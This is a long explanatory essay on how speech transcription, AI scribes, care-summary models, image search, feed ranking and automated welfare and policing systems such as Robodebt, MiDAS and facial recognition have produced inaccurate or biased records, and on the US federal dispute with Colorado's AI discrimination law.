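Trials measure what happens to people after an agency adopts a system, but they seldom test whether the files behind the decisions are accurate. AI systems now write some of those files, including notes of conversations and summaries of long case histories. Other algorithms select the pictures and posts that people use to form impressions of each other. Researchers can check this output against a recording, the original notes or a census.

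### Three kinds of distortion

| Kind of distortion | Invented example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Software records the wrong drug in 2 percent of notes, whoever the patient is | Compare notes with recordings |
| Error concentrated in one group | It does so in 1 percent of notes about native speakers and 3 percent of notes about other people | Compare error rates between groups |
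| Slanted selection of true statements | A man's summary mentions his broken bone, while a woman's summary leaves hers out | Compare what the summaries of similar people omit |

Even random errors can burden some people more than others. If 1 percent of notes contain an invented statement, someone with 50 notes on file has about a 40 percent chance of having at least one such note, compared with 1 percent for someone with a single note. People with the most notes are often those who depend most on public services.

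A slanted selection is the hardest of the three to notice, because a reviewer who checks a summary line by line will find nothing false in it.

### Invented sentences in transcripts

Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, was mostly very accurate in 2023 but sometimes added sentences that nobody had spoken. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened in 13,140 short recordings of 437 people. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The recordings already had human transcripts.

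The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they looked for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than the human version, then checked these by hand. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript went on to describe softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript described dipping sticks in egg wash.

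They found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses invented text that was the same both times. About 38 percent of the affected transcripts contained something potentially harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship or illness. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a garbled passage in which he "killed a number of people".

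Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of recordings of other speakers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). Pauses seem to explain much of the difference. Recordings of people with aphasia were 41 percent silence or background noise, compared with 15 percent for the other speakers. After the researchers controlled for pauses, the number of words and the speakers' demographics, aphasia no longer had a statistically significant effect. The researchers suggest that very old people and non-native speakers might face the same problem, but they did not test this.

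The gap depends on the unit of measurement. People with aphasia spoke fewer words per recording, and their recordings lasted about twice as long. The paper's averages imply about 1.4 affected recordings per thousand words for people with aphasia and 0.8 for the others. Per hour of audio, they imply about 4.0 for people with aphasia and 5.6 for the others. Someone with aphasia would therefore face nearly twice the risk when speaking the same number of words, but not necessarily in an appointment of fixed length.

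Whisper improved quickly. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Nine of these were recordings of people with aphasia, but 12 cases are too few to show whether the gap had widened. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the same 187 recordings. The comparison favors these services, because the researchers had picked recordings on which Whisper failed, and the other services might have failed on different ones.

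OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it continually studied how to reduce such inventions. Later tests still found them in audio without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a newer version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3 percent of clips without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.9 percent on their own clips. They cut it to 27.3 percent by adjusting the model's internal calculations, which slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. These rates do not apply to ordinary conversations, and clips without a speaker cannot show whether errors affect some groups more than others.

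### AI note-takers in clinics and social work

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the medical note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province had approved 20 of these products for purchase. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the tests used two simulated doctor-patient conversations, so the testers knew exactly what had been said.

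All 20 products had at least one problem. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that nine invented clinical information, such as referrals and test orders. Most of the products recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to CP24 (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, says that 30 percent left out information or produced incomplete notes. It also says that the selection process gave limited weight to accuracy and relied heavily on vendors' own claims.

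These figures are the number of products with at least one faulty note, not the number of faulty notes. If every product invented something in a quarter of its notes, about 44 percent of products would do so at least once in two conversations, which is close to the nine in 20 that did. The true rate for any one product could be much higher or lower. Two conversations are also too few to show whether the scribes make more mistakes with particular accents or speech impairments.

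Doctors objected that the audit ignored their duty to review each note before relying on it. The objection is fair, since the tests measured drafts, not finished records. But review probably catches some errors better than others. A doctor may well notice an unfamiliar drug name, but would have to remember the conversation to notice that a remark about the patient's mood was missing.

In Britain, 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care, and some official records have contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts, according to the charity CARE (2026). Its account draws on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Many were enthusiastic about the time they saved. Imogen Parker of the institute also sees great potential in the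 tools, but warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) of serious consequences if staff do not review the output properly. Such interviews can establish that false statements reach official files, but not how often this happens or whose files are affected.

AI notes can also correct human omissions. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four South Korean social workers an AI scribe for two weeks. The workers said it picked up information they had missed during interviews with older clients. A fair test therefore compares AI notes with those a busy person would have written, rather than with perfect notes.

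### Care summaries with the gender changed

A summary can mislead without inventing anything. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested this using London social workers' descriptions of 617 older people and their needs. He used a language model to create a second version of each text with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same illnesses. He excluded texts that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences did not match in length.

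Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019. The table shows how often health-related terms appeared in each model's summaries.

| Model | Physical health, women | Physical health, men | Mental health, women | Mental health, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
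| BART | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |

Only Gemma's differences were statistically significant. It used about 5 percent more physical health terms and 8 percent more mental health terms for men. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. Some of BART's and T5's wording differed by gender, but not consistently in one direction. For example, T5 described one person as "fine" when presented as a man and "dishevelled" when presented as a woman.

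Gemma's average gap was small, but some individual omissions were serious. One man's summary listed hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "health complications". Another man's summary described a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck, while the woman's version referred to her "current situation" and healthcare needs. Gemma called 18 men and one woman "disabled", and used the word "complex", often about a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

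Gemma also began summaries with a phrase such as "The text describes" more often for women than for men. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. When a summary has a maximum length, this opening leaves less room for facts about the person.

To find out whether the models omitted or invented information, Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and checked each match against the original. Across 29,616 summaries, he found only 18 invented terms, 11 about women and seven about men. Gemma's gap therefore came mainly from omission, and the model would have scored very well on a test that counted only false statements.

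The models' output varies from run to run, so any single pair of summaries could differ by chance. The overall pattern is more reliable because it also appeared when Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 invented case notes. These results come from small models from 2024 and texts of no more than 500 words, so they do not show how newer models would summarise a file covering decades. Still, Gemma and Llama 3 produced opposite results, which is a good reason for councils to test the model they plan to use.

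### From a softer summary to less care

English councils allocate care according to need. A manager who reads that a woman has "health complications" may put her lower on the waiting list than a man with delirium and an infection. The person who assesses her may expect a milder case and so recommend fewer hours of help.

Rickman did not measure any of these steps. He thinks a face-to-face assessment should correct some of the first impression, but that expecting it to correct everything would be optimistic. A manager who sees only the summary has nothing to check it against, unlike the child-protection hotline staff who caught wrong scores. More direct language could also harm men, for example if a man repeatedly described as "unable" in his summary loses some say over where he lives.

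Researchers could settle much of this by taking Gemma's two summaries of the same person, editing both to refer to a woman, and showing each care manager one of them at random. Any difference in the hours of care the managers approved would then come from the summaries' content, not from the managers' own views about men and women.

### How old women appear to be

AI systems can also misrepresent whole groups. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, seven models wrote fictitious patient records for 20 diseases, and the researchers compared the shares of men and women in these records with the real distribution for each disease. For most models, the shares differed significantly from the real ones for 17 or 18 of the 20 diseases. The usual exceptions were preeclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex. A diagnostic tool trained on such records could learn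 the wrong sex distribution for these diseases.

The largest study of this kind, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men in every source, although American census data show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce.

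The comparison with the census is strongest for broad industries, because the census does not publish age by gender for individual occupations. The researchers therefore matched 867 kinds of worker in Google's image results to industries. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's images showed men as older. In management, the images exaggerated the age gap. These comparisons cannot show that pictures of a particular occupation, such as accountants, are wrong.

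Most of these pictures are presumably accurate photographs of real people, so the distortion comes from which ones websites publish and search engines show. But some age gaps online are real. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones, according to their birth dates. The researchers recognise that this probably reflects whom the entertainment industry hires and promotes.

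An experiment with 459 Americans tested whether such pictures change beliefs. Some participants searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture of each and estimated the average age of people in that job. The others searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before estimating. In this second group, people who associated a job with women gave estimates 2.15 years lower than those who associated it with men. A single image search per occupation widened this gap by a modest 0.84 years.

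### Résumés that a model wrote and scored

Guilbeault and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini in June 2024 to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, giving it only a job and a name. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less relevant experience than the men. The model invented all the applicants, so the résumés misstated no real person's history. But a model might also make a real woman seem younger and less experienced if it fills gaps in her work history.

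The researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. Over 30 years, that adds up to 1.2 points, a small difference that might still matter in a close ranking. Unlike a paired audit, this comparison does not isolate gender, because the men's résumés contained more experience, which could explain some of their advantage.

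Young women scored higher than young men, which helps reconcile the study with the hiring audit by Gao and co-authors, in which the same model favoured women for entry-level jobs. An audit of entry-level hiring could easily miss a disadvantage that appears only among older women.

### Ranked feeds and beliefs about other people

Like an image search, a social-media feed can mislead users by what it selects. Even if every post is real, an algorithm that shows users mostly their angriest opponents can give them a false picture of their opponents as a whole.

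*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two Twitter (now X) feeds for 806 American users. The researchers collected the ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user first and the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

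Compared with posts in the chronological feed, the posts that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). They also made users feel worse about that side (by 0.17). Users did not say they preferred the algorithm's political posts to those in the chronological feed.

These results make it plausible that the ranking exaggerates how hostile political opponents are, but Milli and colleagues did not test whether users' beliefs became less accurate. The chronological feed also gives a skewed picture of the public, because the people who post most often take up the most space. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that an earlier experiment with about 2 million Twitter users found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. That experiment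 also used a chronological feed as its baseline, so it did not measure how far the ranking departed from the facts.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. News organisations supplied 11 percent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27 percent in the chronological one. Political activists supplied 27 percent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 22 percent in the chronological one.

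Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. For example, users who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The experiment did not test what users knew about the investigations. Seeing fewer news reports might well leave people less informed, but activists can post accurate information and news outlets can make mistakes.

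A direct test would be to ask people on each feed questions with known answers, such as what share of the other party's supporters hold a certain view, and compare their replies with polls. It would have to include people new to the algorithm. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, users who switched the algorithm off did not change their opinions significantly, perhaps because they still followed accounts they had found through it. If the algorithm gives people a false picture of their opponents, switching it off may not be enough to correct that picture.

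## Official inquiries into wrongful accusations

An error in a government file can lead to a debt, a fraud finding or an arrest warrant, and the person affected may have to prove that the file is wrong. Inquiries, courts and auditors have reconstructed several such cases in detail, often using internal documents that outside researchers could not have obtained.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to recover social security benefits it thought it had overpaid. Robodebt followed simple rules, mainly dividing one number by another, and involved no machine learning.

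Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt divided that total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job, earns nothing more and lawfully claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. If her employer reported the whole year as her period of employment, averaging would spread her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. At an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$50, so the system would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. She would get a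 bill for A$5,850, plus a 10 percent penalty, even though she had declared everything correctly.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, investigated how this came about. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that data matching and income averaging both predated Robodebt. Previously, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which tax and benefit records did not match. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Robodebt removed the officer from most cases and treated the employer's figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it. The government planned to apply this process to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

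The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had good reason to know that its income averaging was unlawful. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal put to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the practice was not permissible, but the department did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

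According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. These debts lacked a proper legal basis, but some of the people did owe money. When officials recalculated their debts from payslips, the new figure was sometimes as large as the old one. Averaging income could not distinguish these people from those who owed nothing.

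The inquiry also changed the official view of what had gone wrong. In 2021 the court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the system was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (March 2026) announced that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not acted corruptly. One of the two had misled other officials during the preparation of the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

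The new evidence led to a second settlement. In June, Beach (2026) approved A$475 million in compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, on top of the A$112 million agreed earlier. The settlement covers some bereaved relatives because, as the judge wrote, there are many documented deaths connected to Robodebt. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

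### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The law and the officials who applied it did much of the damage, so NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) leaves out most of what happened when it attributes the scandal to an algorithm.

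The algorithm learned from past cases and, from 2013, scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the riskiest applications went to an official for review, without any explanation of the score. The model therefore influenced whom officials examined, but it did not decide whether someone had committed fraud or how much they had to repay.

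The debts were large because of an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which benefit covers €10,000 and the parent must pay €2,000. If the parent could prove paying only €1,500, the tax authority treated the whole claim as invalid and demanded the full €10,000 back. Reducing the benefit in proportion to the unpaid cost would have produced a bill of about €417. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law until October 2019.

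Officials also made matters worse without relying on a model. They stopped payments to hundreds of families at once because they suspected the families' childminding agency, searched for suspects by nationality, and refused payment plans to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefits affair recovery operation is ‘stuck’* (2022) reports that a tax minister, Marnix van Rij, admitted that institutional racism was a problem in the tax office, and describes families harmed by debt and sometimes separated. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the following month.

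Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection of parents fairer, but once an official opened a file, the change would not have helped a parent with a small gap in the paperwork, whether the parent was Dutch or not.

The exact number of victims is uncertain. By the end of 2023, 68,376 people had applied for compensation. About half of those who had received a preliminary check by then, 33,335 people, were recognised as victims and entitled to €30,000 each. The government had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts, most of it owed by victims of the scandal. In February 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) told parliament that the last full assessments were complete, but that some parents were still waiting for a final settlement of additional losses.

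Four months later, the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from its own staff. NRC drew on seven people closely involved and on internal emails, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, these payments would total at least €600 million. The Dutch Ministry of Finance acknowledged in July that the reports had rightly raised questions. If the reports are correct, the number of people compensated greatly overstates the number falsely accused, although it also omits any victims who never applied.

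### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases, whereas Robodebt was used to claim debts. In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so that someone who had worked for only part of it seemed to have hidden income. They also alleged that it treated failure to answer its questionnaire in time as grounds for finding fraud. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024), the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large penalties had followed automatically.

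MiDAS is known for a 93 percent error rate, but accounts differ on what that figure measures. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to an initial state review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it only to findings that no person had reviewed. The second account fits the other numbers better. A 93 percent error rate across 50,000 cases would mean 46,500 false accusations, but University of Michigan STPP (2024), a university policy programme, puts the total at about 40,000. By the 2017 settlement, the state had confirmed just over 20,000 and had not finished its review.

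Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a similar figure for appeals, with 8 percent upholding the fraud finding and 92 percent not. People who knew they were innocent were presumably more likely to appeal, so this rate may not apply to everyone accused. Even the lowest of these estimates implies that at least two in five accusations were false.

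The 2017 settlement was expected to lead to reversals for more than 35,000 people. According to the Michigan Attorney General (2022), a separate class action sought damages for the seizure of wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases. Some wrongly accused people received none of this money because eligibility depended on when the state had first taken their money (Michigan Public, 2022).

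### Arrests after facial recognition matches

A facial recognition search produces a list of people who look like the person in a photograph. Arresting one of them takes several more steps, and police can discover a mistake at each one.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, describes a common way that a facial recognition match leads to an arrest. Police put the matched person's photograph in a lineup with photographs of five other people and show it to a witness. If the witness picks the matched person, police use that identification to obtain a warrant. This practice contributed to the arrests of Porcha Woodruff, Michael Oliver and Robert Williams in Detroit.

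The software chooses a face that resembles the culprit's, so a witness who picks the same man from a lineup does not independently confirm the match. Suppose police consider a man equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and a witness would pick him 80 percent of the time if he were guilty. In a fair lineup of six, the witness would pick an innocent man about one time in six, so a pick would raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 83 percent. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60 percent of the time, the same pick would raise it only to 57 percent.

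Some officers did even less checking. A Washington Post investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that one police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The Post identified at least eight wrongful arrests and judged that basic police work, such as checking alibis, could probably have ruled out most of these people beforehand.

The number of known cases has since grown, and the ACLU of Georgia lists at least fourteen people, including Kimberlee Williams. OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026) reports that Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according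 to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

Robert Dillon, a Florida man, is also suing over his arrest. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that he is white, whereas most of the people in the known cases are Black. Tests of many algorithms have found higher false match rates for Black faces, which could explain this pattern. But the pattern could also arise because police run more searches for Black suspects, and fourteen or so cases are too few to distinguish between the explanations.

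In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for check fraud in 2024. The ruling lets his lawsuit against the detective go ahead without deciding whether his allegations are true. He alleges in his complaint that the police department's own policy already treated a face recognition match as only a lead. Such a rule evidently offers limited protection if nobody checks whether detectives follow it.

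Detroit's experience suggests that enforceable limits can change police behaviour. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that under stricter rules and a 2024 settlement, police there now run 91 percent fewer facial recognition searches than in 2023. It is unclear how many useful leads the police have lost as a result.

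### How the accused came to carry the burden of proof

The technology in these cases ranged from simple division to face matching, but the errors followed a similar pattern. A mismatch between records or a resemblance between faces was a reason to investigate, but officials or their software treated it as proof. The accused person then had to show that it was wrong.

Many people accused under Robodebt never had a real opportunity to defend themselves. The system asked them for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Its designers deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. By January 2017, the online system had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent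 of those it had processed.

Deanna Amato, whose test case helped end the scheme, learned of her A$2,754 debt only when the government took her tax refund. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says letters about the debt had gone to her old address. In Michigan, the state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio only after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

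Appeals could also succeed without correcting the system. Members of an Australian tribunal repeatedly decided that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. The department recalculated the debts in those cases but still used averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which could have tested the principle, and the original decisions were not published. The Ombudsman's 2017 report accepted the department's assurances, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. In the Netherlands, the court upheld the all-or-nothing rule when parents appealed.

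Poorer people were more exposed at every stage. The welfare systems checked only people who had claimed benefits, and income averaging produced errors mainly for those with unstable work. The average would have been accurate for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, notes in The Conversation that errors were especially likely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

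People with little money were also less able than wealthier people to dispute a mistake. Many had no easy way to use an online system or pay for advice, and the government could deduct an alleged debt from the benefits they were living on, which could leave them unable to pay the rent. An arrest has similar effects. Kimberlee Williams left jail with no phone and no money, and she lost her job.

Robodebt shows how a uniform rule can deepen structural inequality, since the formula was the same for everyone but its errors fell mainly on people in insecure work. It differs from Young's story of Sandy in that nobody in the story broke a rule, whereas investigators found that some of the people behind Robodebt had acted dishonestly.

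### What case records can count

Inquiries usually follow known failures, so they cannot show what share of all automated systems fail. They also rarely measure how many mistakes the earlier manual process made. But inquiries with a scheme's full records can estimate how many people it affected, as in Australia.

Even the number of wrongful arrests is unknown. Another Washington Post investigation, listed in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after facial recognition connected them to a crime. Many never learned of the software's role, because police seldom disclose it. Dividing the fourteen known wrongful arrests by the hundreds of total arrests would not give an error rate, since both numbers are incomplete. An innocent person who accepted a plea bargain without hearing about the match would not be among the known cases and probably would not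 appear in any news report.

Databases of AI incidents collect reports from the press and other public sources, so they have the same gaps. Their entries also vary in how many cases they cover. One record in the AI Incident Database names seven wrongly arrested people from several states. The database also groups later incidents with similar causes and harms under the first one reported. Kevin Paeth and co-authors reviewed more than 750 of its incidents in 2024 and found that some kinds of harm are inherently hard to divide into separate events. A welfare algorithm that harms thousands of people over several years could reasonably be counted as one incident or thousands.

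A rise in the number of entries may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. To measure how often facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, police forces would have to log every search and record whether it led to an arrest and how the case ended. Independent reviewers would need to check a random sample, including cases that ended in a conviction.

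## Whether correcting group disparities distorts the truth

Robodebt officials used an average in place of people's actual earnings. Critics of fairness rules fear that developers will create a different kind of falsehood by altering accurate outputs because they show unwelcome differences between groups. The United States government has adopted this argument and is using it against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems.

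### The federal argument

President Trump argued in Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, that correcting group disparities can distort the truth. His main example was Colorado's law, which he said might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

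In July 2026, the FTC responded with a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies tell customers their systems aim for the best possible answer, and customers believe them. A company that secretly trains a model to put another aim ahead of accuracy therefore deceives its customers, which the FTC Act forbids. One example in the draft is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception, and a company may pursue other aims if it discloses them prominently. Obeying a state law would not excuse hiding them. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's act appeared to coerce companies into altering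 outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives.

Elon Musk's company xAI had already sued Colorado in April. It objected that the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the company's legal claims, which concern free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection.

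The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This claim is about unequal treatment, so a court could accept it even if every corrected output were accurate.

### What Colorado's two laws require

Colorado passed its first law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect.

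| | 2024 law | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" systems that are a substantial factor in decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters | Automated systems that materially influence the same kinds of decisions |
| Main duty | Developers and users of a system must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Developers must supply documentation, and users of a system must notify the people affected |
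| Discrimination | The law's own definition, covering unlawful differences in treatment or impact | Existing discrimination law, with rules on how developers and users share the fault |
| Start date | 30 June 2026, after a postponement | 1 January 2027 |

JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) describes a duty of reasonable care as the core of the first law, which also required yearly impact assessments and gave people a right to appeal against adverse decisions. The law did not require anyone to equalise scores or approval rates. But the federal worry had some basis, because a company that feared liability for unequal results might have adjusted its scores without telling customers.

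Colorado's governor signed the replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). By then a magistrate judge had suspended enforcement of the original act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* says the order protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to two weeks after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. PPC Land reports that the order also covers any law amending the original.

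*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy research centre EPIC, notes that the replacement law drops many of the provisions xAI challenged, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide. The suit was still pending in October, when Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement remained suspended and that the state's attorney general would hold a hearing on detailed rules for the new law. The court has apparently not yet ruled on the constitutional claims.

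The FTC's statement is not final either. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August 2026, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it since. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC reads existing law. In August the agency also announced that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*.

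### Replies to the FTC

Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that Colorado had repealed the contested duty before the FTC published its draft. The FTC answers in a footnote that the revised law "poses many of the same concerns". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, reply that it is inaccurate to describe the new law as a demand to suppress accuracy, since documentation and notices give people more true information. The groups have the stronger argument, because telling an applicant that software helped to reject her cannot make her score false. Companies could still face liability for discriminatory results, but under discrimination laws that existed before Colorado legislated on AI.

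Moriarty, a lawyer who once advised an FTC chair, also finds the legal theory much narrower than the rhetoric, because it applies to companies' claims about their models rather than to the models' outputs. A developer that adjusted its model's outputs to comply with Colorado's rules could also satisfy the FTC by disclosing the adjustment, so the state and federal rules do not conflict in the way assumed in the order.

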